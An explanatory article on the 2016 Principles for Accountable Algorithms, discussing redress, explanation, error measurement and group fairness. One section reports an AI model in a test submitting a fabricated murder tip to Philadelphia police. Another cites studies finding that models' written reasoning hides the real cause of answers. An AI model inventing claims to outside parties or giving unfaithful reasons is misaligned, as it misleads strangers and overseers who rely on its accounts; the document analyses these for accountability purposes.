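# The Principles for Accountable Algorithms (2016): what they ask of system operators and how they have been used

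## What are the Principles for Accountable Algorithms, and how were they written?

The Principles for Accountable Algorithms are guidelines for people who build software that makes, or helps someone make, decisions about other people. The five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computational journalism researcher then at the University of Maryland, wrote them with Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, and eleven other researchers. They appeared in November 2016 as *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* on the website of FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning), a research community with an annual workshop. The rest of the document outlines a Social Impact Statement, which the operator, meaning the organisation that builds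 or runs a system, publishes at launch to record how the system meets the five principles.

### Four kinds of decision

An algorithmic decision system is this kind of software together with its data and the people who run it. Many of its decisions are small and easy to overlook. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a February 2016 article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Diakopoulos sorted these decisions into prioritising, classifying, associating and filtering.

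Prioritising means putting things in order, so that some get attention at the expense of others. New York City ranks buildings for fire-code inspections so that inspectors, who have limited time, first visit those most likely to need urgent repairs. Diakopoulos used that example in *Algorithmic Accountability: On the Investigation of Black Boxes*, a report on the *Columbia Journalism Review* website. Classifying means assigning someone or something to a category. In Boston, a system wrongly classed a man's driving licence as fraudulent, and he could not work until the authorities sorted it out. Associating means creating a link between two things. Google's autocomplete linked a German man's name to "scientology" and "fraud", and he sued for defamation and won. Filtering means including some information and excluding the rest, as when a website screens readers' comments for abuse. Removing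 a comment that was not abusive may be censorship.

Real systems combine these steps. A program that summarises information, for instance, first ranks the material and then filters it. In *We need to know the algorithms the government uses...* (May 2016), Diakopoulos added that the rules behind all four kinds may be "human-crafted or data-induced", meaning that programmers write some of them and software derives others from past data.

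### The premise: a human is responsible

When software learns its rules from data, people can say "the algorithm did it", because no programmer wrote the rules down. The Principles for Accountable Algorithms, written by thirteen authors, rejects this excuse at the start. It says that people design algorithms and the data that drive them, so there is "always a human ultimately responsible" for what an algorithm decides or helps to decide, and it expressly includes machine learning. Diakopoulos had already listed some of the human choices involved: the criteria, what the software optimises, the training data and the meaning of the categories.

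The premise doesn't specify which human is responsible, whether the engineer who picked the training data, the manager who approved the launch, or the official who acted on a score. In the February article, Diakopoulos conceded that it is hard to establish who is responsible for a particular error in collective work. Under the responsibility principle, the operator avoids this difficulty by naming one person in advance to put things right, whoever caused the fault.

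In *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (2018), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Noëlle Rohde compared three sets of guidelines and called the premise indispensable to a professional ethics for the field. But Rohde objected to the choice of readers. The principles' stated aim is to help "developers and product managers" design and implement systems in publicly accountable ways, which leaves out the bodies that commission a system, the policymakers who set its terms and the institutions that use it. The objection is fair, because a public agency that buys a scoring tool usually decides whether a person can appeal against a score, and the developer may have no say.

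Principles for Accountable Algorithms leaves several terms vague on purpose so that the principles can apply in many settings. Readers are meant to interpret the principles in context and revisit them during design, implementation and release. But two operators can both claim to follow the principles while doing very different things, because the text doesn't define what counts as an "unjust" impact or who counts as a "stakeholder".

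### What the authors mean by accountability

Diakopoulos, Friedler and their co-authors write that accountability "includes an obligation to report, explain, or justify algorithmic decision-making", and also an obligation to mitigate negative social impacts and potential harms. The "or" makes the first obligation fairly light, because on a literal reading an operator can meet it by reporting what a system does without justifying anything.

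The standard definition of accountability in the research literature is more demanding and comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) divides it into seven parts. An actor has a relationship with a forum and must explain and justify its conduct to that forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, an organisation or the general public. For a welfare agency, it might be a court, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee.

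According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), researchers on algorithmic accountability widely use this model. *LAAF* (2026) explains that the model improves on looser definitions by specifying to whom the actor must answer, on what grounds, against what standards and with what consequences. *LAAF*, a framework for applications built on large language models, reduces the relation to five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications), all of which must be present for accountability to exist.

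The Principles are incomplete by that test. The operator is the actor, the five principles can serve as standards, and the Social Impact Statement supplies part of a process. Users, outside auditors and the public could form a forum, but the text gives them no power to make the operator answer and sets no consequences for failure. The Principles do go further than Bovens in one respect, because they give the operator a duty to mitigate harm. An operator could meet Bovens's requirements to explain itself and face judgement, fully and honestly, and still leave the person whom the system harmed no better off.

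### From seven principles to five

The Principles began at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre in Germany where computer scientists meet. Seminar 16291, "Data, Responsibly", ran from 17 to 22 July 2016 and had 39 participants, including social scientists and data journalists. The organisers, Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, wanted a research agenda for computer science (*Data, Responsibly*, 2016). Participants suggested topics for seven working groups, and one group took up principles for accountable algorithms, although guidelines for developers were not among the four goals on Schloss Dagstuhl's page for the seminar.

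*Dagstuhl Reports* (2016), the centre's periodical, published that group's draft in November. Diakopoulos and Friedler signed the entry and credited the work to the same thirteen people named on the published version, all of whom had attended the seminar. The draft lists seven principles in alphabetical order.

| Dagstuhl draft | Published version |
|---|---|
| Auditability | Auditability |
| Error and uncertainty | Accuracy |
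| Explainability | Explainability |
| Fairness | Fairness |
| Human experimentation | Left out |
| Privacy | Left out |
| Responsibility | Responsibility (moved to first place) |

The group kept the wording of the five surviving principles and only renamed one, from "error and uncertainty" to "accuracy". The old name was the better description, because the principle requires the operator to find the sources of error, log them and state them openly, not to reach a set level of accuracy. A system that is often wrong could satisfy it if its operator is candid about the errors and plans for them.

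The published version dropped two of the draft's principles, on human experimentation and privacy. The first told developers to consider the ethics in advance, including possible harms to users and others, ways to reduce undue risk, and how to disclose harms. The second told them to protect users' privacy in decisions and in data "derived or inferred" from information about them. The published version says both subjects are "well-covered elsewhere" but encourages readers to include them in their overall assessment. For details, as Rohde notes, it refers them to the OECD Privacy Principles, an international set of rules on personal data, and to the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethics for research on human subjects.

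Rohde still considers the absence of data protection a weakness. The case for leaving out human experimentation also seems weak, because the Belmont Report addresses biomedical and behavioural research, and a company that tests two rankings on its customers may not think it is doing either.

The final version also adds a Social Impact Statement and a remark about vague terms. The draft in *Dagstuhl Reports* ends after the seventh principle.

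In the published version the five principles come to this:

- Responsibility: give people outside the organisation a visible way to seek redress for harm, and name someone inside it who must remedy problems promptly.
- Explainability: make sure that someone can explain the decisions, and the data behind them, to users and other stakeholders in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: identify, log and state the sources of error and uncertainty in the algorithm and its data, so that the operator can prepare for the expected and the worst cases.
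- Auditability: disclose enough for interested third parties to examine and criticise how the algorithm behaves.
- Fairness: ensure that decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects across demographic groups.

"Principles for Accountable Algorithms" describes its five principles as "equally important" and gives no rule for cases where two of them conflict, such as when full disclosure to auditors would help people manipulate the system. The outline for the Social Impact Statement does raise that particular problem as a question for the operator to answer.

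### The essay in *MIT Technology Review*

Diakopoulos and Friedler presented the same five principles to a wider public in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* (2016), an essay published in *MIT Technology Review* on 17 November. They reworded the principles, and some of the changes affect what an operator would have to do.

The best-known difference between the published principles and the essay concerns responsibility. The principles do not mention the law, but the Social Impact Statement asks who is responsible if the product harms users, which could easily be read as a question about liability. In the essay, Diakopoulos and Friedler write, "This is not a statement about legal responsibility". They mean avenues for redress, public dialogue and someone with internal authority to change the system. This could be as simple as giving a member of the technical team the power and resources to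 make changes, and publishing that person's contact details.

The essay is clearer than the published explainability principle about who should get an explanation. The principle lists "end-users and other stakeholders". When a criminal court uses a risk score, the end-user is arguably the judge, and the defendant is only a stakeholder. The essay puts the people affected by the decision first. Diakopoulos and Friedler use this same example, arguing that defendants and their lawyers could challenge mistakes or faulty data if someone explained the scores to them. They also reject the idea that a neural network rules out a meaningful explanation.

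The fairness principle changes the most. The published principles require the operator to ensure that discriminatory effects do not occur. The essay instead sets out a procedure, in which the operator evaluates every algorithm that makes decisions about individuals for such effects, then releases and explains the results and the criteria. This is a weaker requirement, but an outsider can check whether the operator has met it. The essay also allows for private audits, modeled on those in accounting, where an operator has proprietary information to protect. The published text mentions this option only in the questions for the Social Impact Statement.

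The essay also defines accountability slightly differently, as an obligation to "report and justify". With "and" in place of "or", doing only one is no longer enough.

### Authors and date

Thirteen people wrote the Principles, but some readers have credited them to the two who wrote the essay. *Making algorithms accountable*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length, credits the five principles to "two researchers", although the essay mentions work with "some colleagues". Eleven of the thirteen held university or college posts. The other two, Solon Barocas at Microsoft Research and Cong Yu at Google, worked for companies whose products fall within the scope of the principles.

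*Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2016, can also be confused with the Principles because it has a similar title and contains a list of five. Its list gives categories of information to disclose (human involvement, data, the model, inferences, and the presence of an algorithm) and came out of a 2015 workshop on news media. Diakopoulos is the article's only author, and it appeared five months before the Dagstuhl seminar.

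The web page with the Principles carries no date, so citations differ. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019) dates them to 2018. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) gives no date and names an ACM conference as the source, although FAT/ML was a separate workshop series. Rohde also dates them to 2018 but lists a download date of 14 March 2018, so the year is probably when Rohde read the page. Rohde also places the Dagstuhl seminar in June, a month too early.

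Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, dates the Principles to 24 November 2016. This is consistent with the essay, which shows that the list had shrunk to five by 17 November, and with the seven-principle draft, which came out the same month. Since the exact day depends on one table, "November 2016" is the safer citation. The Principles were early, as 88% of the guidelines in the survey came out after 2016.

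## What does an operator owe the people its system affects?

Under the responsibility and explainability principles, an operator owes people a way to have harm put right and an account of how it reached a decision about them. Each principle is one sentence long, so most of the practical content is in the outline for the Social Impact Statement, which lists questions to answer and "initial steps to take".

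### Responsibility, step by step

Under *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, the operator starts by designating a person who is responsible for the algorithm's social impact. It also has to state who can decide on changes to the system at the design stage, before launch and after launch. The outline doesn't require these to be the same person, so an operator could meet both requirements by naming a head of ethics who answers letters and a product manager who makes all the decisions. Diakopoulos and Friedler's essay in *MIT Technology Review* is stricter, since it requires one member of staff to have both the decision-making power and the published contact details.

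Next, the operator publishes contact information so that "users" know what to do when something goes wrong, but that word is too narrow. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software has never used it and may not know it exists. The principle covers "adverse individual or societal effects" on anyone, so the operator should put the contact details where that tenant will see them, such as in the rejection letter.

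Redress means that someone reviews the decision, corrects it or compensates the person for it, so a contact address is only the start. The outline leaves the process to the operator, with no deadline beyond the word "timely" in the principle and no rule on who should do the review. At a minimum, the reviewer needs access to the data behind the decision and the authority to overturn it.

The operator should also plan for unintended consequences. The plan can be part of ordinary maintenance, but it should include monitoring after launch, because people complain to an operator only when they notice a harm and know where it came from. A job applicant whom a program ranks 400th hears nothing from the employer and has no reason to blame the software.

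The last step is a "sunset plan" for risks from the algorithm or its data after active development ends. Suppose the team behind a benefits-scoring tool moves to another project while the agency keeps using the tool. As the claimants change, the scores become less accurate, and no one is left who can fix them. A sunset plan would state when the agency switches the tool off, what it does with the personal data, and who handles complaints about old decisions.

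### Why it is hard to name one person

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), she and three co-authors revised the barriers for systems that learn from data and argued that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome.

The barrier of many hands is the most familiar. Nissenbaum found it at several levels. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product, different groups of engineers write different modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds more stages. One group defines the problem and chooses the data, another picks the type of model, others train many versions and keep the one with the best score, and another monitors the system in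 use. If a hiring tool turns out to be biased, the bias may have entered with the data and grown when the developers selected a model, so several groups contributed to it and none caused all of it.

"Bugs" are the second barrier. Programmers have long treated some errors as a natural hazard of software, for which no one is to blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that this excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because a statistical model is bound to get some cases wrong. Their example is a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. In 10,000 images, about 600 wrong answers are expected, and the developers can describe every missed cancer among them as normal performance. But people chose to release the system at that accuracy and decided what would happen to the patients it got wrong.

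People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions. The 2022 paper adds that mathematics can be a scapegoat too. When journalists found racial bias in a risk score used in criminal justice, its maker, Northpointe, blamed the incompatibility of different definitions of fairness and pointed to one measure that showed no bias. Cooper and colleagues similarly object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it places accountability on software. The title of the Principles is open to the same objection, although the text assigns responsibility to people from the start.

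The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights over software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does, often in terms of service that few people read. Companies can also blame the user. Cooper and colleagues cite accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Autopilot, where the company could say that the driver had misused an interface whose limits were unclear.

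Appointing one person to put things right avoids the problem of many hands, and the 2022 paper supports this approach. The accountable person may not have caused the harm, but may hold a senior post, have money to pay or be able to explain what happened. The other barriers remain, because that person can still reply that the system performed within its expected error rate or that the terms of service exclude the claim. A redress process therefore has to examine what happened to the individual and cannot answer a complaint with an average score for the whole model.

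Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountability, which means answering for harm, from liability, which means paying compensation for it. For some harms they favour strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault and whoever was best placed to prevent the damage pays for it. That would require legislation, so the Principles, as a voluntary document, can't impose it.

### When the model belongs to someone else

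Many products now rely on a general-purpose model that one company, the provider, supplies and another, the deployer, builds into a service it offers to people. Cooper and colleagues anticipated this in 2022, pointing to pre-trained models such as Google's BERT, which small firms could adapt for their own purposes. Harm can arise because the provider designs the model for general use while the deployer has a specific use in mind. If the provider was vague about what the model was suitable for, it may share the blame. Many people also contribute to each pre-trained component, which makes it hard to assign responsibility within the component too. Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult but technically possible to trace such harms.

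The Principles address "algorithm creators" and do not divide the duties between a system's provider and its operator. Suppose a housing association uses a language model from an outside provider to sort repair requests, and the model ranks a family's broken boiler as minor. The association knows the family and can send an engineer the same day, but it can't retrain the model or describe the training data. The provider could do both, but doesn't know about the family. A named person at the association can therefore provide redress for one bad decision, but needs a counterpart at the provider to prevent the next one. The contract should name that counterpart and say how much notice the provider must give before changing or withdrawing the model. Without that notice, the association can't plan the system's retirement, because the provider decides when it happens.

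### A test case: the false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The tip claimed that the sender had seen "someone matching the description" in the area, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The website contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites Anthropic's account.

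Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The company found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. The police department says Anthropic notified it nine days later, on 7 October; Anthropic says 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

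The case is relatively simple because Anthropic was both the provider and the operator, so no other company held the records or controlled the model. The delay still came to 81 days, which raises the question of which steps in the Principles would have shortened it.

Public contact details and a complaints process would not have helped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Even if an officer had opened the spam folder, there was no sender to complain to, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty. People can seek redress only if they know whom to ask. An agent that fills in forms on other people's websites could make this possible by identifying itself and its operator in each submission.

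Monitoring would have made the largest difference, since detection took 72 of the 81 days. A check that flagged every form sent to an outside website could have caught the tip within hours. Anthropic had the means to search its records at scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, followed by Claude's review of the 9.2 million flagged. The company was looking for break-ins to real computer systems, and reported no further cases as severe as the four it knew of. A search with that threshold could miss a false tip, which is a milder event. A monitoring plan therefore has to list the kinds of harm to look for, including harm to people with no connection to the product.

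The step's wording is also a weakness. The outline calls for "post-launch monitoring plans", but this was an internal test with no launch. An operator could read this literally and monitor nothing until release, even though an agent with live internet access can affect strangers from its first run.

A named person with the authority to act could have shortened the last nine days. Anthropic said that it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. A plan for unintended effects could instead require the operator to send the affected body a brief warning at once and the full findings later. The plan for retiring the system is not relevant to this case.

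Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has also built tools that blocked all the cases in its report when it tested them. These are the right kind of measures because they do not rely on a stranger to notice the harm.

### Explainability, step by step

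A person who wants redress usually needs to know the reasons for a decision first. Under the Principles' outline for the statement, the operator first identifies its users and stakeholders and decides how much of the system it can explain to them. It then plans how to explain decisions, in the non-technical terms that the principle requires, to both users and the "subjects of those decisions". In some cases, an automatically generated explanation for each decision may be appropriate. That suits a lender with thousands of applications a week better than a school that uses software to place a few pupils.

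People should also be able to see the data the operator stores about them and have a process for changing it. This may be the most useful step for an individual, because it is easier to prove that an entry is wrong than that a formula is. The accuracy principle covers finding out how common data errors are.

An operator that uses machine learning has further steps to take. It describes the training data, including how, when and why the data was collected and sampled. It also describes how and when it collects or infers the data about an individual that it uses in a decision. It discloses its data sources as far as it can and explains how it cleaned or transformed the data. Finally, it considers whether a directly interpretable model would work, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the result, such as a short list of rules or a points table. An operator can complete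 this last step and still choose a neural network, because it only has to consider the simpler model.

### One refusal, explained in two ways

Explaining a system means describing how it treats everyone, and explaining a decision means giving the reasons for one result. An operator can do either without the other. In an invented example, a lender scores loan applications by adding up points for four factors and approves anyone with 180 or more.

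| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 60 | −40 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 25 | 50 | −25 |
| Length of employment | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Income | 70 | 55 | +15 |
| Total | 145 | 210 | −65 |

To explain the system, the lender lists the four factors it counts, says it set the points by studying how earlier borrowers repaid, and gives the pass mark of 180. Every applicant gets the same text, which is useful to a journalist or a regulator but doesn't explain why this applicant failed.

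American law has required the other kind of explanation for decades. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its rules, Regulation B, require a lender to give "specific reasons" for refusing credit. A description of the lender's general policy is not enough. The reasons must accurately reflect the factors the lender considered and may not omit a principal one. Official guidance adds, however, that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. One method the guidance accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. In the example, these are a short credit history, many recent inquiries and a short time in employment.

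The applicant knows what counted against her, but not what would have changed the result. She was 35 points short. Suppose she checks her data and finds that most of the inquiries belong to someone with a similar name. Correcting the record would raise her score on that factor to the average and her total to 170, but she would still be refused. If her credit history had been average instead, she would have scored 185 and received the loan. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her this, because a lender need not describe exactly how each factor affected the application.

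The arithmetic works because the model is a points table. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, and engineers use separate tools to estimate which inputs mattered most. These tools can disagree about the same decision, and O'Shaughnessy cites research in which data scientists had no reliable way to choose between them. Some explanations also change when the input changes slightly. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer credit in the United States, took the view that lenders cannot excuse themselves by saying their technology is too complicated to understand. It warned that reasons drawn from an approximate copy of a model might not be accurate enough. The bureau's position has shifted with the party in power, but the rule itself gives lenders a reason to prefer interpretable models. Some firms sell credit software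 designed to comply with it.

O'Shaughnessy also records a dispute over whether such notices do any good. An officer at one lender said the rule makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world which variables they rely on. Other analysts find that the notices rarely give consumers anything they can act on. Both may be right, because having to give reasons can make a lender more careful even when the notice is of little use to the consumer.

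### Do explanations help people?

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, and much depends on what the explanation is meant to achieve. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers any better. Wording that matched the model's level of confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

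The closest evidence on people affected by a decision comes from *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). The study gave 267 participants a loan-approval scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The different effects of explanation and contestation support the decision to put explanation and redress in separate principles. But the study measured how fair the process seemed, so it doesn't show whether people could spot an error in it.

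Relying correctly on a system is a different skill, and it matters most for the official or employee who acts on a recommendation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Earlier studies had often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. In the maze studies they did, provided that checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Larger payments for correct answers also affected how much people over-relied. On this account, people skip explanations that take too much effort to check, so a caseworker with five minutes per file will probably ignore a two-page report on each score.

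The largest of these projects, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), found that seeing a model's inner workings made people worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. In preregistered experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone received the same predictions, but some participants saw how the model calculated them and others did not. The number of inputs also varied. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely. The researchers suspected that information overload explained the missed mistakes.

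None of these experiments followed real applicants through a real appeal, and most participants had little at stake. Still, the experiments justify testing an explanation before relying on it. An operator could give a sample of people a refusal letter with a deliberate error and count how many find it.

### The reasons that language models give

A language model can produce a fluent reason for any output, in the non-technical terms that the principle calls for, but that reason may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, either by rearranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always option A or by adding a remark that suggested a wrong answer. Both changes drew the models towards wrong answers. The suggestion lowered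 accuracy more, by about 36 percentage points for GPT-3.5 across 13 kinds of task when the prompt contained no worked examples. The models' written reasoning defended the wrong answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned the bias.

Later models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering do better, but not well enough to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a model used them. The written reasoning included the hint in an average of 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. These models date from early 2025, and the rates for current ones will differ, but an operator still can't tell from the text alone whether a stated reason is the real one.

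If the lender in the example replaced its points table with a language model, the refusal letter might give a convincing but false reason, such as a short credit history when the applicant's postcode had led to the refusal. A better check is to change one fact in the application, run it again repeatedly and see whether the outcome changes. This tests the effect of each fact directly, but it takes many runs and can miss facts that matter only in combination.

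### Legal rights to an explanation

Part of what the Principles recommended in 2016 is now law in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years lawyers disagreed over whether this meant explaining the system or the individual decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that argument on 27 February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract that cost about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and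 intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant above could not get that information under Regulation B.

The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Principles have no such mechanism for individuals and let the operator decide how much it can explain.

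The same regulation also gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. These rights are close to the responsibility principle's avenue of redress, except that a person can enforce them.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act extends the idea to decisions in which a human takes part. It covers most systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

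Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the core high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but the right in that article depends on a system counting as high-risk under the rules that would be postponed. When an applicant can use the right in practice therefore also depends on the amended timetable.

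Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer. A bank that buys its scoring model must explain the main elements of a decision to refuse credit, even if only the provider knows how the model weighs them. The bank therefore needs a contract that gives it this information before it refuses anyone.

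## How should an operator measure errors and compare groups?

The accuracy and fairness principles both require an operator to count errors. For accuracy, the operator finds out how often its data and decisions are wrong. For fairness, it counts the errors separately for each demographic group and compares them. Suppose a city uses a tool to flag benefit claims for fraud checks. The tool scores 2,000 claims and flags 300, and the city stops each flagged claimant's payments for eight weeks while an investigator looks into the claim. This example and its figures are invented, but governments have run similar systems.

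### Where the errors come from

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* calls for the operator to log its sources of error but doesn't specify what an entry should contain. The city could record what went wrong, how someone noticed, how many claims it affected and what the staff did about it. Typical entries would be an income figure a year out of date, or two claimants with the same name whose records the software merged.

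The operator also evaluates the provenance of its data (where each item came from) and considers alternative sources. For the city, the most important item is the outcome the tool learned from. Old case files mark a claimant as ineligible only if somebody investigated. If investigators used to concentrate on one district, the files contain more known cases from that district, and the tool will send investigators back there. A better source would be a random sample of claims that the city investigates regardless of their score. The city also needs that sample to estimate how many ineligible claimants the tool misses.

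### Checking records by hand

The most specific step in the outline is a validity check. Early in development, before anyone derives new data from the old, the operator draws a random sample of its records, checks them manually and publishes the overall error rate. The city compares 400 records with the original documents and finds mistakes in 20, or 5%. Another 400 records would give a slightly different figure, so the city should publish a margin as well. The usual 95% interval is

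p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate and n is the sample size. Here it runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%. To halve its width, the city would have to check 1,600 records. It should also explain what it counted as a mistake, since a wrong phone number does a claimant less harm than a wrong income.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a real check of this kind. ProPublica, an American news organisation, matched defendants' risk scores to their criminal records by name and date of birth. Clerks had entered some names and dates incorrectly, so ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% were wrong, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

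The check did not catch a larger mistake. ProPublica was studying who was arrested again within two years, so it should have kept only defendants it could follow for that long. It applied this rule to people with no new arrest but not to those who were arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found 998 reoffenders who did not belong in the dataset. Including them raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. A record-by-record check would have missed this mistake because each of their records could have been correct. An operator should therefore log the rules for selecting records as well as the errors in them.

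### From wrong data to wrong decisions

A sensitivity analysis measures how much uncertainty in the input affects the output. The city shifts reported incomes by 5%, runs the tool again and finds that 45 of the 300 flagged claims, or 15%, are no longer flagged. For those 45 people, a small error in one figure decides whether they keep their payments. The city should also test the 1,700 unflagged claims, because the same shift may cause some of them to be flagged. It should then compare the 5% shift with the errors its hand check found. If the wrong incomes were typically off by 20%, the shift was too small.

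The operator then decides how to communicate the uncertainty of each decision. The city could mark the 45 claims as borderline and require an investigator to confirm the income before anyone stops a payment. For the other flags, the investigator should know how often the tool is wrong. If 180 of the 300 flagged claimants are ineligible, a typical flag has a four in ten chance of being wrong. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Diakopoulos suggested disclosing the average range of a system's confidence values. That would inform the public, but an investigator needs the confidence value for the specific claim under review.

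The outline also includes a question about realistic worst cases. For an eligible tenant, the worst case might be losing eight weeks of payments and then the flat. For the city, it is many errors at once. If an employer's payroll file lists monthly wages as weekly ones, the tool could flag the whole workforce overnight. The 5% error rate doesn't capture this risk, because it is an average over unrelated mistakes. An automatic stop when the number of flags suddenly doubles would be a better safeguard.

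Finally, the process for correcting a person's data has to cover training data and decisions too. If a claimant proves that an income figure is wrong, the city has to correct it, recalculate the score, and restore the payments if the claimant is no longer flagged. It also has to correct the entry in the training data, or the next version of the tool will be trained on the same error.

### Counting errors by group

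The outline's first step for fairness is to talk to people who know the social setting. It lists eight characteristics to consider, including race, sex, ability status and country of origin. A benefits adviser might add another, such as having several short-term jobs, which often leaves a person with inconsistent income records. The operator then calculates the rates and types of error for each group and assesses the possible effects.

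Suppose the city's claimants fall into groups A and B, with 1,000 people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 100 | 200 |
| Eligible | 900 | 800 |
| Ineligible and flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Ineligible and missed | 40 | 80 |
| Eligible but flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 10% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are ineligible, and the false negative rate is the share of ineligible people whom the tool misses. Both are the same in the two groups. The false positive rate is the share of eligible people whom the tool flags, and it is more than twice as high in group B.

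This gap follows from the other figures. Let p be the share of a group that is ineligible. Among N claimants, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) eligible people gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

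For group A, this is 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 4.4%. For group B, only the first fraction changes, giving 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 10%.

The formula comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which also shows how to calculate the harm caused by the gap. The difference between the groups in the average penalty for innocent people is the size of the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. When the penalty is eight weeks without payments, eligible people in group B lose about three more days of benefit on average than those in group A.

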